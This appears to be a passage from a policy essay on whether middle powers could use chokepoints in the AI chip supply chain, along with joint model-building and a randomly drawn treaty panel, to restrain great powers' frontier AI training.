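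Small countries could hold the codes that keep AI chips running as well as large ones could, which would give them power that doesn't depend on armies or trade. Suppose nine neutral governments each hold part of the code, and six must contribute for the chips to keep running. Any four could then stop a great power's training run by doing nothing. But a rival that won over four of them could also cripple the great power, since the same chips may be running hospitals and banks. If only three of the nine had to contribute, sabotage would require winning over seven, but the great power could protect a forbidden run by winning over three.

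A great power might buy chips with somebody else's lock on them if it could not get advanced chips any other way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) bases a proposed treaty on that incentive, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would work well on importers, but the United States designs most of the chips, so it is an open question whether anyone could withhold something it needs.

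### What chip suppliers could withhold

Several middle powers could, at least on paper, use their place in the AI supply chain to bind stronger states. Belfield notes that many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, while the goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Besides TSMC's factories in Taiwan and ASML's machines in the Netherlands, the MIRI Technical Governance Team points in a LessWrong essay to the fast memory beside each processor. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung dominate that market, along with the American company Micron.

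| Who | What it could withhold | Why it might not dare |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines, spare parts and servicing | ASML builds part of its best machines in California |
| Taiwan | Finished AI processors | It relies on the United States for defence against China |
| South Korea | Memory | It hosts American troops, and its companies have factories in China |
| Japan | Chip-making chemicals and equipment | It hosts American troops |
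| European Union | Access to a market of 450 million people | Its companies use American models and cloud services |

Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019. This shows that a small country can withhold technology from a great power when another great power backs it. It also shows how slowly such pressure works. Seven years later, and after American limits on chip sales, Chinese AI laboratories are some months behind the leaders.

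Withholding equipment works slowly because a country that loses its suppliers keeps the chips it already has. If leading AI supercomputers would otherwise have doubled in performance every nine months, a complete cut-off leaves the country with half the capacity it expected after nine months and a quarter after eighteen. This is a severe penalty for a government that plans ahead, but it barely hinders a training run that needs only three more months on existing chips. Chips also wear out and go out of date, as the MIRI team notes, but this takes years.

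Restricting market access works faster. The European Union can fine companies or order them to withdraw a model, and an American developer that lost European customers would see its revenue fall within a quarter. But a government that thinks AI will decide its security probably won't give up a training run to protect its companies' sales in Europe.

### What the great powers could do in return

In 2025 China successfully pressured the Dutch government by blocking exports of simple, cheap chips. In September the government had taken control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes chips for cars. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, where much of the packaging takes place, and European carmakers warned that their production lines would stop. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after about six weeks of pressure.

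The United States has more ways to retaliate. It could withhold AI models, cloud computing, Nvidia's processors or the software that engineers use to design chips. Every supplier in the table except the European Union as a whole also has an American security promise that it could lose. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht concludes that middle powers "have no leverage" over the United States and China. He thinks their governments care less and know less about AI than the governments they want to restrain. He also expects both great powers to see any middle-power proposal as a trick to help its sponsors catch up.

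Weaker states do have some leverage, since TSMC could do more damage to American AI than any navy could. But leverage is of little use to a government that can't risk using it, and for Taiwan a quarrel with Washington could be fatal. Leicht's evidence that governments weren't paying attention is their muted response in 2025 to an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. The call by 22 countries for mandatory testing in September 2026 suggests that some of them are paying more attention now, though signing a declaration takes much less courage than cutting off chip supplies.

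Acting together would help somewhat. Suppose American retaliation could do 40 units of damage in total, and a halt is worth 15 to each of four supplier countries. If the Netherlands acted alone, it would lose 40 and gain 15. If all four acted and shared the damage equally, each would lose 10 and gain 15. But one missing part is enough to stop production, so each supplier would like another to be the one that refuses. Washington could also offer three of them exemptions and punish the fourth.

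### Building rather than withholding

Most recent proposals for middle powers aim to make them stronger rather than to cut anyone off. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" such as the European countries build frontier models together. It argues that a country without its own models must either use foreign ones, which the United States or China can restrict or shut off, or fall behind. No single middle power can afford to build frontier models alone, but together they have the researchers. Of the 100 most cited people in AI, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

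In Nash's terms, the plan would improve the middle powers' outside option. A Europe with its own models could risk annoying the United States, and Abecassis and colleagues mention that the models would be useful in later negotiations.

Getting enough compute is the hard part. The blueprint's chart puts the United States at the equivalent of 1,079,000 top-end chips in October 2025 and the other six G7 countries together at 79,000. The European Union plans five large sites with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. That would be a substantial increase, but American capacity will have grown several times over by then. The blueprint projects that one leading cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, close to the €20 billion it counts in European commitments for all five sites. Abecassis and colleagues reply that clever methods can make up for some of the shortfall, as the Chinese company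 DeepSeek showed.

The plan also has a drawback for anyone who wants a halt, because it creates a third competitor at the frontier. Europe might use its project to negotiate a place in an agreement and then comply with it, but the project might also give the United States and China another reason to hurry.

Forethought's 2026 proposal gives the same supplier countries a less prominent role, with votes and keys inside an American-led project that they help to build. The MIRI team would put them in a coalition with both great powers, whose members together could make it "virtually impossible" for anyone else to produce the best AI chips. That seems right, and joining such a coalition is probably the most useful thing suppliers can do. They can stop a third country from exploiting an American-Chinese pause and add pressure when one great power is trying to make the other keep its commitments,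 but they are unlikely to stop the United States by themselves.

### When a random panel could referee

These cases suggest a much narrower role for a randomly drawn panel than governing AI. The panel could settle disputes of fact between powers that have already agreed on the rules, as the third-country judges in The Hague settled disputes about debts.

Such a panel would need a narrow question. Three competent strangers could determine from power records and chip logs whether a site ran more than 10^24 operations. They could also determine whether a government refused entry to inspectors on 4 March. But they couldn't settle whether continual learning is too dangerous to allow in the same way, and a government that lost on that question because of who was drawn for the panel would have a fair complaint. The panel would also need somebody to bring it evidence, and the Korean commission never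 had anyone to do that.

The powers would have to consent before they knew which disputes would come up. They could also help choose the pool, which is how the claims tribunal made its outsiders acceptable. Suppose a neutral office lists 60 qualified people and each power strikes 15. At least 30 remain, and the office draws a panel from them for each dispute. States could serve instead of individuals. If the United States and China each struck the 40 governments it most distrusted from the other 191 UN members, at least 111 would remain.

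The lottery would then make bribery expensive. If one power had secretly bought 6 of the 30 candidates, it would control a majority of a three-person panel about 9% of the time. On a panel of seven, that falls to 1.6%. A panel with a narrow question could also finish its work in a week, leaving little time to approach its members.

Limiting what a finding can do would help persuade great powers to accept the panel. If the panel is wrong 5% of the time and a finding pauses a run for 60 days, at a cost of $10 billion, a great power would lose an average of $0.5 billion on each case it should win. If a finding meant surrendering $500 billion of chips, the average loss would be $25 billion, and a great power would be foolish to agree to be bound.

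The parties to the treaty would have to enforce the panel's findings. The treaty could specify that a finding against China, without a new vote, releases the United States from its own limits until China complies, stops chip suppliers' shipments to China, and forfeits any deposit China has made. The panel members could all come from countries with no chips and no army. The likelihood that a random draw would leave out both great powers looks like a serious problem for a governing committee, but it would be an advantage for a referee.

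This works only while at least one great power wants the rule kept. The US government, which paid the American judges, cared whether Iran paid. Similarly, the chance that one power will be released from a limit threatens the other only if the other fears what its rival would do next. If the United States and China both wanted to resume training, they could agree to ignore the panel, or never send it a case.
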